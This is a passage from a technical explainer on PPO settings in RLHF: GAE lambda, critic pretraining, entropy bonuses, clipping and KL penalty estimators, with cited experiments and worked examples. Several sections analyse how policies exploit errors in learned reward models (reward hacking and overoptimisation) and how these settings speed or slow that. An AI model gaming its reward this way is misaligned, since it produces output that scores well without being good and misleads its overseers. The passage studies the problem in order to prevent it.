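At 0.95, the direct share halves about every 13.5 tokens. In a 50-token summary, the first token receives about 8% of the score directly. Singhal and colleagues measured an average answer length of 230 tokens after PPO on WebGPT. In an answer of that length, the first token receives less than 0.001% of the score directly.

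The rest of the score can reach early tokens only through the critic. In standard PPO, the critic's training target at each position is its old prediction plus the GAE advantage, so the same lambda applies to these targets. The critic first learns to predict the score near the end of the response. Those predictions then help train its earlier ones, and over many batches the information moves back towards the prompt. Until then, the advantages of early tokens reflect little of the score, although they include nearby KL penalties.

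With a learned reward and a low lambda, human judgements affect most tokens through two learned models, the reward model and the critic, and the critic has to keep adjusting as the policy changes.

### Starting the critic from the reward model

RLHF implementations commonly start the critic as a copy of the reward model, since both networks read text and output a number. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this can ruin training when responses are long. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason step by step through competition mathematics. A program checked each final answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if not. With a lambda of 0.95 and a critic copied from a reward model, responses became much shorter at the start of training, and accuracy fell too.

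Nothing in the checker obviously favoured short answers, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages and found that they were biased upwards, more so for earlier tokens. They argue that a reward model, because it learns to score finished responses, tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. A critic copied from it therefore predicts a low return early on and a higher one later, even when the policy's expected return hasn't changed. Each such rise produces a positive one-step error, and GAE adds these errors up. For example, if the prediction rises by 0.01 with every token, λ = 0.95 adds about 0.2 to the advantage of any token far from the end. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this bias made the policy favour early tokens and stop sooner.

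Their remedy is to train the critic before the policy. They froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic on the actual returns (λ = 1) until its predictions were good. After this pretraining, the response length no longer collapsed. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that the longest pretraining overfitted the critic.

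Zheng and colleagues tested critic initialisation on a learned reward and found that it mattered much less than it did for Yuan and colleagues. A critic that started from the supervised fine-tuned model, with a new output layer, converged to similar results as one that started from the reward model, and the choice affected only numerical stability early in training. Pretraining the critic made training more stable, and they recommend it in place of a learning-rate warm-up. Response length probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, since Yuan and colleagues' policies could write thousands of tokens. Zheng and colleagues also used a KL penalty in these tests, while Yuan and colleagues used none.

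### Separate lambdas for the policy and the critic

The policy's advantages and the critic's targets can use different lambdas. Yuan and colleagues argue that the critic should use 1, which makes its target the observed return. The reward's contribution then doesn't fade with distance, and the target doesn't depend on the critic's own predictions. Fitting the critic to these noisy targets is ordinary regression, which they found tolerates noise well. Policy gradients suffer more from noise, so the policy may do better with a lower lambda.

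They compared these variants on AIME, with responses and prompts of up to about 8,000 tokens:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO, critic copied from the reward model, λ = 0.95 | 5.6% |
| PPO, pretrained critic, one shared lambda | 29.4% |
| PPO, pretrained critic, separate lambdas | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |

With twice the length limit, their method reached 48.8% and GRPO reached 38.9%. In another set of runs, they kept the critic's lambda at 1 and varied only the policy's. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1.

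The last of those runs has the same AIME accuracy as the shared-lambda run in the table, so the shared lambda may have been 1 instead of 0.95. If so, the gain from 29.4% to 41.9% came from lowering the policy's lambda, and the table doesn't show how much the critic benefits from a higher lambda.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that a critic trained with a different lambda from the policy's adds no further bias to the policy gradient. This holds for *V*(sₜ), the prediction that GAE subtracts. But when the policy's lambda is below 1, its advantages also contain the critic's later predictions. Errors in those predictions can still bias the gradient, so separate lambdas help only to the extent that they produce a better critic.

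*VAPO* builds on this work with the same size of model and another checkable reward for mathematics. Because a lambda of 0.95 covers most of a short response but only the tail of a long one, it ties the policy's lambda to the response length *l*:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × *l*).

This gives 0.95 for 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. A token 5% of the way back from the end receives about 37% of the score directly, whatever the length. The first token receives almost none of it, so the method depends on a good critic for most of the response.

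The full method scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, against 5 for plain PPO. The researchers then removed its seven changes one at a time. Without critic pretraining, the method collapsed as plain PPO had and scored 11. It scored 33 without separate lambdas and 45 without the length-dependent lambda. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

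### Values just below 1

Many comparisons of lambda test no value between 0.95 and 1, so they can't show whether one would have done better. Venkatraman and colleagues cite DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) as an example, which compared only these two values for long responses. As the decay table shows, 0.95 and 1 are almost opposite extremes for a response of several thousand tokens.

To test this range, Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with λ = 0.999888 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles that a program can check. At this λ, the first token of an 8,192-token response receives 40% of the score directly. Lowering λ from 1 to this value significantly improved the reward, both with an ordinary critic and with one that was given the correct answer. The evidence is training curves averaged over two runs per setting, so the size of the gain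 is uncertain. The paper's main experiments on these puzzles limited responses to 6,144 tokens, a length at which the first token would receive about 50% of the score directly.

A lambda of exactly 1 can also work well. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes two projects that set both lambda and gamma to 1. Open-Reasoner-Zero found that these settings made plain PPO notably stable. Logic-RL found that PPO with these settings clearly beat GRPO, though only on one set of logic puzzles. Both projects trained on reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check.

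The best λ probably depends on how good the critic is as well as on response length. At λ = 0.99, early tokens in responses of several thousand tokens get almost no direct signal, yet this setting worked best for Yuan and colleagues, who had pretrained their critic thoroughly. Venkatraman and colleagues trained their critic for only 20 updates before starting to train the policy, and they tested only one λ, which was much closer to 1.

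The rest of *LE CRITIQUE* covers ways to make the critic more accurate at λ = 1. Its "privileged" critic is given information that the policy lacks, such as the solved grid of a Sudoku puzzle. This critic explained more of the variation in rewards than an ordinary one and led to higher training rewards in all four settings tested. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid without the solution amounts to solving much of the puzzle. A second method, TETHER, limits the effect of a weak critic by blending its predictions with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. Training starts with this group average alone, and the critic's weight grows only as its predictions improve on that average. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks it was tested on, but the group average alone beat TETHER on Sudoku.

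These rewards were all checkable. On a learned reward, a privileged critic would predict the reward model's scores more accurately, including the wrong ones.

### Lambda and gamma in RLHF

Older RLHF work mostly set lambda below 1. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9, and Gao and colleagues used 0.95. Yuan and colleagues trace the 0.95 convention to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate over an episode and the returns are very noisy. A reward model gives one bounded score at the end of a response, so there is less noise to remove. That is a reason to set lambda to 1, as some RLHF implementations do. Setting it to 1 also keeps the critic's errors from biasing the gradient. *Back to Basics*, whose experiments used learned rewards, makes a similar argument.

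Lowering γ, unlike lowering λ, changes the training objective as well as the advantage estimate. With γ = 0.99, a score of 3.9 is worth about 2.4 at the start of a 50-token response and 1.4 at the start of a 100-token one, so discounting rewards the policy for finishing early. If the score is negative, discounting rewards it for delaying the end. The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, yet adding 10 to every score would make the incentive to finish early much stronger.

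*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee et al., 2025) recommends adjusting λ instead of γ for the additional reason that a γ below 1 produces errors even when the critic's prediction stays constant from token to token. If the critic predicts 3 before and after a token and γ is 0.99, the one-step error is 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03.

### Whether lambda affects exploitation

If the critic predicted the learned reward perfectly, every lambda would give the same advantages on average. Lambda would affect how noisy the updates are, and so how fast the policy learns, but PPO would train the policy toward the same responses. Any further effect of lambda on exploitation has to come from the critic's errors or from noise in finite batches.

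One argument for a low λ is that it protects the policy from outliers. Suppose the critic predicts a score of 3 throughout a 200-token response, and the reward model wrongly gives it 8. With λ = 1, every token gets an advantage of 5, for a total of 1,000. With λ = 0.95, the last token gets 5, the one before it 4.75, and so on, for a total of about 100. Before any normalisation of the advantages, the mistake has about a tenth as much effect on the policy. If nothing like it happens again, the critic never learns to predict it, and the early tokens get hardly any credit.

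This smoothing does little against reward model errors that recur. If the reward model overrates confident openings on every prompt, the critic soon learns to predict a higher score whenever one appears. GAE then credits the opening with that increase, with less noise than at λ = 1, so PPO may learn the exploit faster. A policy also finds recurring errors most easily, so a low λ seems to protect best against the less dangerous errors, those that don't recur.

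One argument against a low lambda is that it gives the policy a second model to exploit, the critic. Training then reinforces actions that lead to text the critic overrates, even if the final score is ordinary. A critic initialized from the reward model might inherit its tendency to overrate fabrications, including half-finished ones. However, the critic keeps learning from the policy's new responses, while the reward model usually stays frozen, so the critic's errors should be easier to correct. They may last longer when the critic's targets also use a low lambda, because those targets then consist largely of its own predictions.

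The length collapse that Yuan and colleagues observed is a clear case of a policy following its critic's errors. It looks different from reward exploitation because accuracy fell, and the reward fell with it.

Lambda can also lengthen responses. Fatemi and colleagues analyse PPO with one terminal reward and a loss averaged over each response's tokens. Let *R* be the score minus the critic's last prediction. With λ below 1, the direct contributions of *R* to all the advantages add up to about *R*/(1 − λ), however long the response is. Averaged over *T* tokens, that is

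*R*/(*T*(1 − λ)).

For λ = 0.95, the average advantage per token is 0.2 × *R* in a 100-token response and 0.02 × *R* in a 1,000-token response. PPO therefore discourages each token of a bad response much less when the response is long, and encourages each token of a good response more when the response is short.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four mathematics problems that it consistently failed to solve, so the reward was always −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. This growth can't have been reward exploitation, because every response earned the same reward. The analysis assumes that *R* has the same sign as the reward, which may not hold for a learned score once the critic has adjusted to its level. Still, PPO shortened responses in one of these experiments and lengthened them in another, though neither change was rewarded. Longer answers after RLHF are therefore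 weak evidence of a biased reward model unless the reward model is also found to favour length, as Singhal and colleagues showed for theirs.

There is little direct evidence on how λ affects training with a learned reward. Zheng and colleagues compared several values of λ on their Chinese reward model. The advantage estimates varied less at λ = 0 than at λ = 1, but were numerically less stable during training. For this comparison, they reported the critic's values and the advantages but not human ratings of the responses, and they list λ among the settings of minor importance. Gao and colleagues measured a gold reward but did not vary λ.

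The large effects of lambda all come from experiments with checkable rewards, where a policy that earns more reward is usually solving more problems. DeepSeek-AI used only rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack neural reward models during large-scale training. Yuan and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero because their policy could not hack the checker the way it could hack a general reward model. Their lambda settings may well make PPO more efficient on a learned reward too, but without a KL penalty the policy could also start exploiting the reward model's errors sooner.

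## What an entropy bonus does when the reward is learned

The entropy bonus rewards varied output regardless of the reward model's scores, so it can keep a policy from settling on a single exploit. But it also rewards variety when the tokens make no sense, and with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, it can push the policy into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

### The bonus and its optimum

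If a policy gives token *i* the probability *pᵢ* at some position in a response, its entropy there is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*.

Entropy ranges from zero, when one token has all the probability, to log *N*, when all *N* tokens are equally likely. For 50,000 tokens, the maximum is 10.8 nats. PPO averages the entropy over the positions in a batch, multiplies it by a coefficient α, and adds the result to the clipped objective.

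To see what this does, take a single choice among *N* tokens with known rewards *rᵢ*. The best policy maximises

Σ *pᵢrᵢ* − α Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one token to another can't raise the total, so the derivative *rᵢ* − α log *pᵢ* − α must be the same for every token. Solving for *pᵢ* gives

*pᵢ* ∝ exp(*rᵢ*/α).

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrators choose according to a similar formula.

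A KL penalty with coefficient β replaces log *pᵢ* with log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*), where *qᵢ* is the token's probability under the reference policy. The same steps then give

*pᵢ* ∝ *qᵢ* exp(*rᵢ*/β).

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy picks tokens uniformly at random, so it penalizes the policy for moving away from random text.

The KL penalty also contains an entropy bonus, because

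−β Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*) = β*H* + β Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*.

Zheng and colleagues accordingly describe encouraging exploration as one of the KL penalty's two roles. The other role comes from the last term, which a plain entropy bonus lacks. This term penalizes the policy for tokens that were improbable before training, by 13.8β for a token with a reference probability of one in a million.

### From ten actions to 50,000 tokens

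Suppose one good token out of 50,000 has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. With α = 0.1, the good token has a weight of exp(10), or about 22,026, and each of the others has a weight of 1. The best policy gives the good token a probability of 22,026/(22,026 + 49,999), or about 31%. The other 69% is split among the worthless tokens, which each have a probability of only about 0.0014%.

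With a KL penalty of the same strength and a reference policy that gives the good token a probability of 0.5, the token's probability rises to over 99.99%. The result now depends on the combined reference probability of the bad tokens, not on how many there are. The advantage disappears if the reference policy gives every token, including the good one, a probability of 1 in 50,000. The result is then 31% again.

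The same entropy bonus is harmless when there are few options:

| Options | Probability of the good one at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.96% |
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 50,000 | 31% |
| 150,000 | 13% |

The good option is chosen more than half the time only if its reward exceeds the others' by about α log *N*, which is 0.22 for ten options and 1.08 for 50,000.

Entropy bonuses help in classical control tasks but often do nothing for language models, or make them worse. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to differences in the number of available actions and the share of them that are reasonable. An Atari game has about ten actions, and even random ones often lead to valid states. A language model chooses from about 150,000 tokens, and in most positions only a few of them continue the text sensibly. The bonus adds a tiny amount of probability to each of the others, which can add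 up to a substantial total.

The damage also accumulates with response length. If the policy picks a nonsensical token with probability ε at each step and can't recover from it, a response of *T* tokens stays coherent with probability (1 − ε)^*T*. At ε = 0.001, this probability is 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512 and 1.7% for 4,096. Real models can sometimes recover from an odd token, so these figures are pessimistic.

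Huang and colleagues tested how the limit on response length changes the effect of an entropy bonus, running PPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with checkable rewards. On competition mathematics, entropy coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy when responses could have at most 512 tokens. At limits of 4,096 tokens and above, every coefficient they tried reduced accuracy. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% to nearly zero.

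To remedy this, Huang and colleagues compute the entropy only over plausible tokens, either the two most probable ones or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes a similar restriction, with a coefficient that adapts during training. Huang and colleagues report that their version beats both plain PPO and the standard bonus on mathematics, Countdown and a preference task about helpful and harmless responses. On the preference task, however, they measure success by the reward, which exploitation can also raise. They also select the plausible tokens with the current policy rather than a fixed reference policy, so the tokens of an exploit count as plausible once training makes them probable.

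### One exploit or thousands of bad responses

One argument for an entropy bonus is that it keeps the policy exploring. PPO learns from score differences between the policy's own responses, so learning stops if the policy writes nearly the same response to a prompt every time. Researchers call this loss of variety entropy collapse.

Variety is also useful with a learned reward because, with no bonus or penalty, the optimal policy always writes the response with the highest learned reward, even if another scores almost as well. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in their sampling tasks, where the goal is to produce each object with a probability proportional to its given reward *R*. They use log *R* as the reward and set α = 1, which makes each object's probability proportional to exp(log *R*) = *R*. Without the entropy term, and with a reward only at the end, the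 optimal policy produces only the object with the highest reward. They note that this fits the collapse in an early attempt to use PPO for such tasks.

A made-up example shows both the benefit and the risk of an entropy bonus. Suppose a prompt has 20 good answers with a learned reward of 1.0, one exploit with a learned reward of 1.1, and 10,000 incoherent responses. The reward model gives the incoherent responses a middling 0.5 because it was not trained on such text. The reference policy divides 99% of its probability evenly among the good answers and the exploit, and 1% among the incoherent responses. The table shows how often the optimal policy produces each kind of response.

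| | No bonus or penalty | Entropy bonus, α = 0.1 | KL penalty, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 0% | 22% | 88% |
| The exploit | 100% | 3% | 12% |
| Incoherent responses | 0% | 75% | 0.01% |

The entropy bonus suppresses the exploit more than the KL penalty does, but mostly by replacing it with incoherent responses. Without those responses, it would have given good answers 88% of the time, the same as the KL penalty.

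Real reward models give different incoherent responses different scores. Suppose the scores of those 10,000 responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest would typically be about 1.66, well above the original exploit. A policy that samples widely from such text is more likely to find responses the reward model overrates, and PPO then reinforces whichever scored best. An entropy bonus can therefore make a known exploit less common while helping the policy find new ones. A collapsed policy stops exploring, so it is unlikely to find either better answers or new exploits.

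### Entropy bonuses on learned rewards

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty. They used RLOO instead of PPO to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries that scored well on a learned reward. GPT-4o mini then compared the models' summaries with reference summaries.

They also put the bonus into the reward instead of adding it to the loss. For a response *y* with |*y*| tokens, the total reward was

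*r*(*x*, *y*) − (α/|*y*|) log π(*y* | *x*).

The average of −log π(*y* | *x*) is the entropy of the policy's distribution over whole responses. Without the division by |*y*|, every extra token would add to the bonus. At an average of 1 nat per token and α = 0.01, a 200-token summary would get a bonus of 2 and a 100-token summary a bonus of 1, in addition to any extra reward the reward model gives for length.

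Zykova-Myzina and colleagues point out that putting the bonus in the reward causes a further problem in PPO. PPO reuses the advantages for several epochs, so they contain a bonus computed from the policy that generated the batch, even after the policy has changed. The first gradient step is correct, but later ones omit a correction to the entropy term. A bonus in the loss avoids this because PPO recalculates it at every step.

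At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three of Çağatan and Akgün's models quickly overoptimised, whatever the entropy coefficient, while runs with a KL penalty stayed stable. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and improved on its starting point, but it did about as well with the entropy coefficient set to zero. The largest model was also stable at 10⁻⁷. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat the model it started from.

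Entropy tended to fall in the stable runs and rise in the overoptimised ones. We would expect this if the policy were moving into unfamiliar text, but it doesn't show that the bonus caused the overoptimisation. The policy may have become less coherent for other reasons, and that may have raised entropy. The researchers also call this evidence correlational. Each setting had only one training run, so the middle-sized model's odd behaviour may be chance. Still, the bonus did not prevent overoptimisation in any of the models at the higher learning rate.

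Zheng and colleagues had more success with PPO itself. On their Chinese reward model, all the constraints they tried on the policy led to convergence, but only an entropy term or a KL penalty kept training stable for long. The entropy term, however, was very sensitive to its settings. They added it, with a weight of 0.01, to a PPO configuration that normally converged, and compared training with and without a clip on the term. Changing the clip threshold by only 10% made training fail.

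The entropy bonus enters the loss with a negative sign, so the optimiser tends to make the bonus as large as it can. A threshold presumably removes the incentive to raise entropy past a certain point. If the threshold is too loose, the policy can keep raising the objective by becoming more random, without improving its responses.

Earlier studies outside RLHF had found conflicting results on whether entropy bonuses help, and Zheng and colleagues think the bonus's sensitivity to settings and code can explain the conflict. Even when the bonus worked, their training curves showed no obvious advantage over the KL penalty, which they recommend instead.

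### Why entropy collapses

Even without a bonus or penalty, each PPO update changes the policy's entropy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out the direction of this change for a single token. A network first gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Raising the logit of token *k* by a small amount δ raises its probability by δ*p_k*(1 − *p_k*) and lowers every other token's probability by δ*pᵢp_k*. Putting these changes into the entropy formula gives

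change in *H* ≈ −δ*p_k*(*H* + log *p_k*).

Making a token more likely raises entropy if its probability is below exp(−*H*), where *H* is the current entropy in nats, and lowers entropy if its probability is above that. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.375 nats and the threshold is 0.69. Rewarding the first token lowers entropy, while rewarding either of the others raises it. Penalising a token has the opposite effect.

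A full gradient step also changes the other tokens' logits, so the dividing line moves somewhat. Over a whole batch, Wang and colleagues show that entropy falls when advantages are positively correlated with the deviation of *p_k*(*H* + log *p_k*) from its average under the policy. In practice, this happens when positive advantages go mostly to tokens the policy already favours. They observed this in training on mathematics problems, where high-probability responses were more often correct than unusual ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that entropy collapse comes mainly from tokens with positive advantages, and it controls entropy by changing the weight of those tokens in the loss.

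The formula suggests that reinforcing an exploit of a learned reward would raise entropy while the exploit is rare and lower it once the exploit dominates. This could explain why entropy rose in Çağatan and Akgün's overoptimised runs, while Zheng and colleagues' collapsed policy wrote increasingly predictable text. Neither study tested this explanation.

### The two clip limits and entropy

PPO's clip range also affects entropy, and its upper and lower limits have opposite effects on it. With the usual range of 0.2, a token that starts at probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because rising to 1 is an increase of only 11%. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The upper limit therefore mostly restrains rare tokens, whose growth would have raised entropy.

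Rare tokens also reach the lower clipping limit more easily. A token with probability 0.01 reaches it when its logit falls by 0.23, while a token with probability 0.9 needs a fall of 1.25. Making rare tokens even less likely concentrates the policy, so the lower limit helps preserve entropy.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effects of clipping on entropy by training on random rewards. Such rewards contain nothing to learn, so to a first approximation the unclipped updates cancel out on average, and any steady change in entropy comes from clipping. Their proofs cover simplified versions of the training algorithm and assume that one token has most of the probability at each position. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before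 training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. In a randomly initialised network, whose probabilities were nearly uniform, clipping did not affect entropy in this way.

With both clipping limits set to 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger influence, and entropy fell during training on random rewards in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. A fall in entropy during PPO therefore does not by itself show that the policy has found an exploit, or that it has learned anything.

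Park and colleagues then measured the effect of each limit with true rewards and the AdamW optimiser. They made four copies of a model after one update and changed only the clipping in the next update. The lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015 to 0.0016 nats. These changes are small, but they come from a single update.

The obvious way to preserve entropy is to raise the upper clipping limit. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, sets the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one, a change called "clip-higher". Wang and colleagues cite measurements from DAPO in which the clipped tokens typically had probabilities of at most about 0.15. Their formula implies that letting the probabilities of such tokens grow further usually raises entropy.

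Park and colleagues tested the extreme case, removing each limit in turn while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. They averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks and three training runs:

| Clipping | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

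Without the upper limit, the model solved more problems at least once, but its average accuracy hardly changed. Fifteen other combinations of limits, tested on a smaller model, showed the same pattern. Higher entropy was associated with more problems solved at least once, but had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

Wang and colleagues' own method leaves out updates that would change entropy unusually strongly. They tried two versions with PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on 500 held-out mathematics problems rose from 41.0% to 46.1% with one version and to 44.5% with the other. Gains on the 2024 and 2025 AIME were 0.4 to 1.6 points, which could easily be noise.

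All of these clipping experiments, except those with random rewards, used a program to check mathematics answers and assign the reward. A checker can pick the correct solution from 32 varied attempts, so variety is useful even if average accuracy stays the same. A learned reward can't reliably pick the correct solution, as the best-of-20 results on number puzzles showed.

A looser upper limit also lets exploits spread faster. The exploit in the earlier example, which grew by 20% per iteration, took 34 iterations to reach about half of all responses. At 30% per iteration, it would take 24. Rare good responses could grow faster too, so the effect on the true reward depends on whether the reward model scores them higher than the exploits. A looser limit only lets PPO reinforce sampled tokens with positive advantages more strongly, while an entropy bonus directly rewards the policy for raising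 the probability of thousands of tokens it has never sampled. A looser limit should therefore push the policy into incoherent text less than a bonus does.

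## The KL penalty and the distance from the starting policy

The KL penalty is a more direct way to keep the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained to score, because it lowers the reward when the policy writes text that is improbable under the reference policy. Neither clipping nor an entropy bonus keeps the policy close to that kind of text.

### How the penalty reaches each token

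When a response is finished, the training program computes a log-ratio for each token,

*uₜ* = log(π(*yₜ*)/π_ref(*yₜ*)),

where both probabilities take the preceding text into account. It subtracts β*uₜ* from the reward on that token and adds the reward model's score *r* to the last one. The whole response earns *r* minus β times the sum of its log-ratios. Averaged over responses that the current policy writes, this sum is the KL divergence from the reference policy.

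The log-ratio for a single token can be negative. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the reference policy gave it 0.4, *uₜ* is −0.69 and the reward includes a small bonus for that token. This bonus pushes up the probability of tokens that training has made less likely than they were under the reference policy.

The penalties enter GAE like any other reward. With γ and λ both at 1, the advantage of token *t* is

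*r* − β(*uₜ* + *uₜ₊₁* + … + *u_T*) − *V*(*sₜ*).

Each token is penalized for its own log-ratio and for the log-ratios of the tokens that follow, so a likely first word gets a lower advantage if it tends to lead to text that is unlikely under the starting policy. With a lower λ, the reward model's score and the later penalties count less the further they are from the token, while the token's own penalty still counts in full. For early tokens, the penalty can therefore outweigh the score until the critic learns to predict the score.

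An exploit that adds 1 to the score can outweigh the KL penalty even if it depends on a token with a reference probability of only 0.001. If the policy raises that probability to 0.5, the log-ratio is 6.2, and at β = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.31. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the token by exp(1/β), so the exploit stays below half of all responses only if β is above 1/log(999), or 0.145. At β = 0.05, it stays below half only if the token's reference probability is below about two in a billion.

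The effect of the KL coefficient β depends on the scale of the reward scores. Doubling every score changes the optimal policy in the same way as halving β, so coefficients from different studies are hard to compare.

Zheng and colleagues also describe PPO-Penalty, a variant that replaces clipping with a penalty on KL divergence from the policy that generated the batch. Its coefficient is often written β, like the coefficient of the penalty on divergence from the starting policy, but its reference policy changes every iteration. Like clipping, it limits how far the policy moves in each iteration, but not its total distance from the starting policy.

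### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

A fixed coefficient sets the price of moving and leaves the distance open. An adaptive one aims at a distance and changes the price to reach it. In the rule from OpenAI's 2019 RLHF work, the program measures the KL divergence after each batch, computes the relative error *e* = KL/target − 1, cuts it off at −0.2 and 0.2, and sets

β_new = β(1 + 0.1*e*).

If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the update rule clips the relative error from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the KL coefficient β by 2%. At that rate, β takes 35 iterations to double, so the rule can correct a slow drift but not a sudden jump.

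An adaptive coefficient adjusts to the scale of the scores, but it also falls whenever the policy's KL from the starting policy is below the target. If the true reward peaks at 4 nats and the target is 6, the rule weakens the penalty for moving past the peak.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO usually puts the penalty in the reward. GRPO popularized adding an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiating it instead. The gradients from the two methods can differ a lot, even though the methods look equivalent.

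Three estimates, which Schulman described in a blog post, are in common use. For a token with log-ratio *u*, they are

- k1 = *u*
- k2 = *u*²/2
- k3 = exp(−*u*) − 1 + *u*.

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference policy gave them 0.25 and 0.75. The KL divergence is 0.144 nats, and its gradient with respect to the logit of A is 0.275. The estimates give these averages:

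| Estimate | Average value | Gradient from the reward | Gradient from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.161 | 0.040 | 0.275 |
| k3 | 0.144 | 0.025 | 0.250 |

k1 and k3 both have the right average value, but only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the right gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why. Changing the policy changes the KL divergence in two ways. It alters the log-ratio of each token, and it alters how often the policy samples each token. Differentiating an estimate in the loss captures only the first effect, and putting it in the reward captures only the second.

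For k1, the first effect averages exactly zero, so k1 in the reward gives the full gradient and k1 in the loss adds only noise. For k3, each placement gives part of the gradient, and the two parts add up to 0.275. k3 does especially badly in the reward because it is never negative. Token B has become rarer than it was in the reference policy, and k1 increases the reward for sampling it, whereas k3 reduces that reward and so lowers B's probability further.

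*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The runs used RLOO, which has no critic, and KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Several runs with k1 in the loss were unstable, and k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient.

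Of those two, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions that it hadn't trained on. For Llama the gains were 16% and 4%. These results support putting k1 in the reward, as PPO already does in RLHF.

k3 in the loss is stable because it does restrain the policy, though with a different penalty. Tang and Munos show that for a single choice its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, which averages over what the reference policy would write. The optimal policy then has the form

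π(*y*) = βπ_ref(*y*)/(*c* − *r*(*y*)),

where the constant *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This form is much weaker against rare exploits. Take a response with a reference probability of 0.001 that scores 1 more than every other response:

| β | Exploit with the ordinary penalty | Exploit with the swapped penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 50% |

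The swapped divergence hardly depends on how rare the exploit was under the starting policy. It mostly measures how much probability the ordinary responses have lost, so the exploit ends up with a probability of roughly 1 − β. A developer who reuses the KL coefficient from a PPO setup in a GRPO one could lose most of the protection against the exploit without noticing, because training would remain stable.

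How much this matters depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a checkable reward, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at each KL divergence. They suggest that the two divergences are nearly equal at short distances. But when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them, the correct gradient brought the models together, while k3 made little progress. Neither paper tested a learned reward, but a policy that has found an exploit its reference policy rarely produces is far from that reference on the tokens that make up the exploit.

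KL loss terms computed token by token also ignore how a token changes the text after it, whichever KL estimate they use. When PPO includes the KL penalty in the reward instead, the penalties on later tokens affect the earlier token's advantage.

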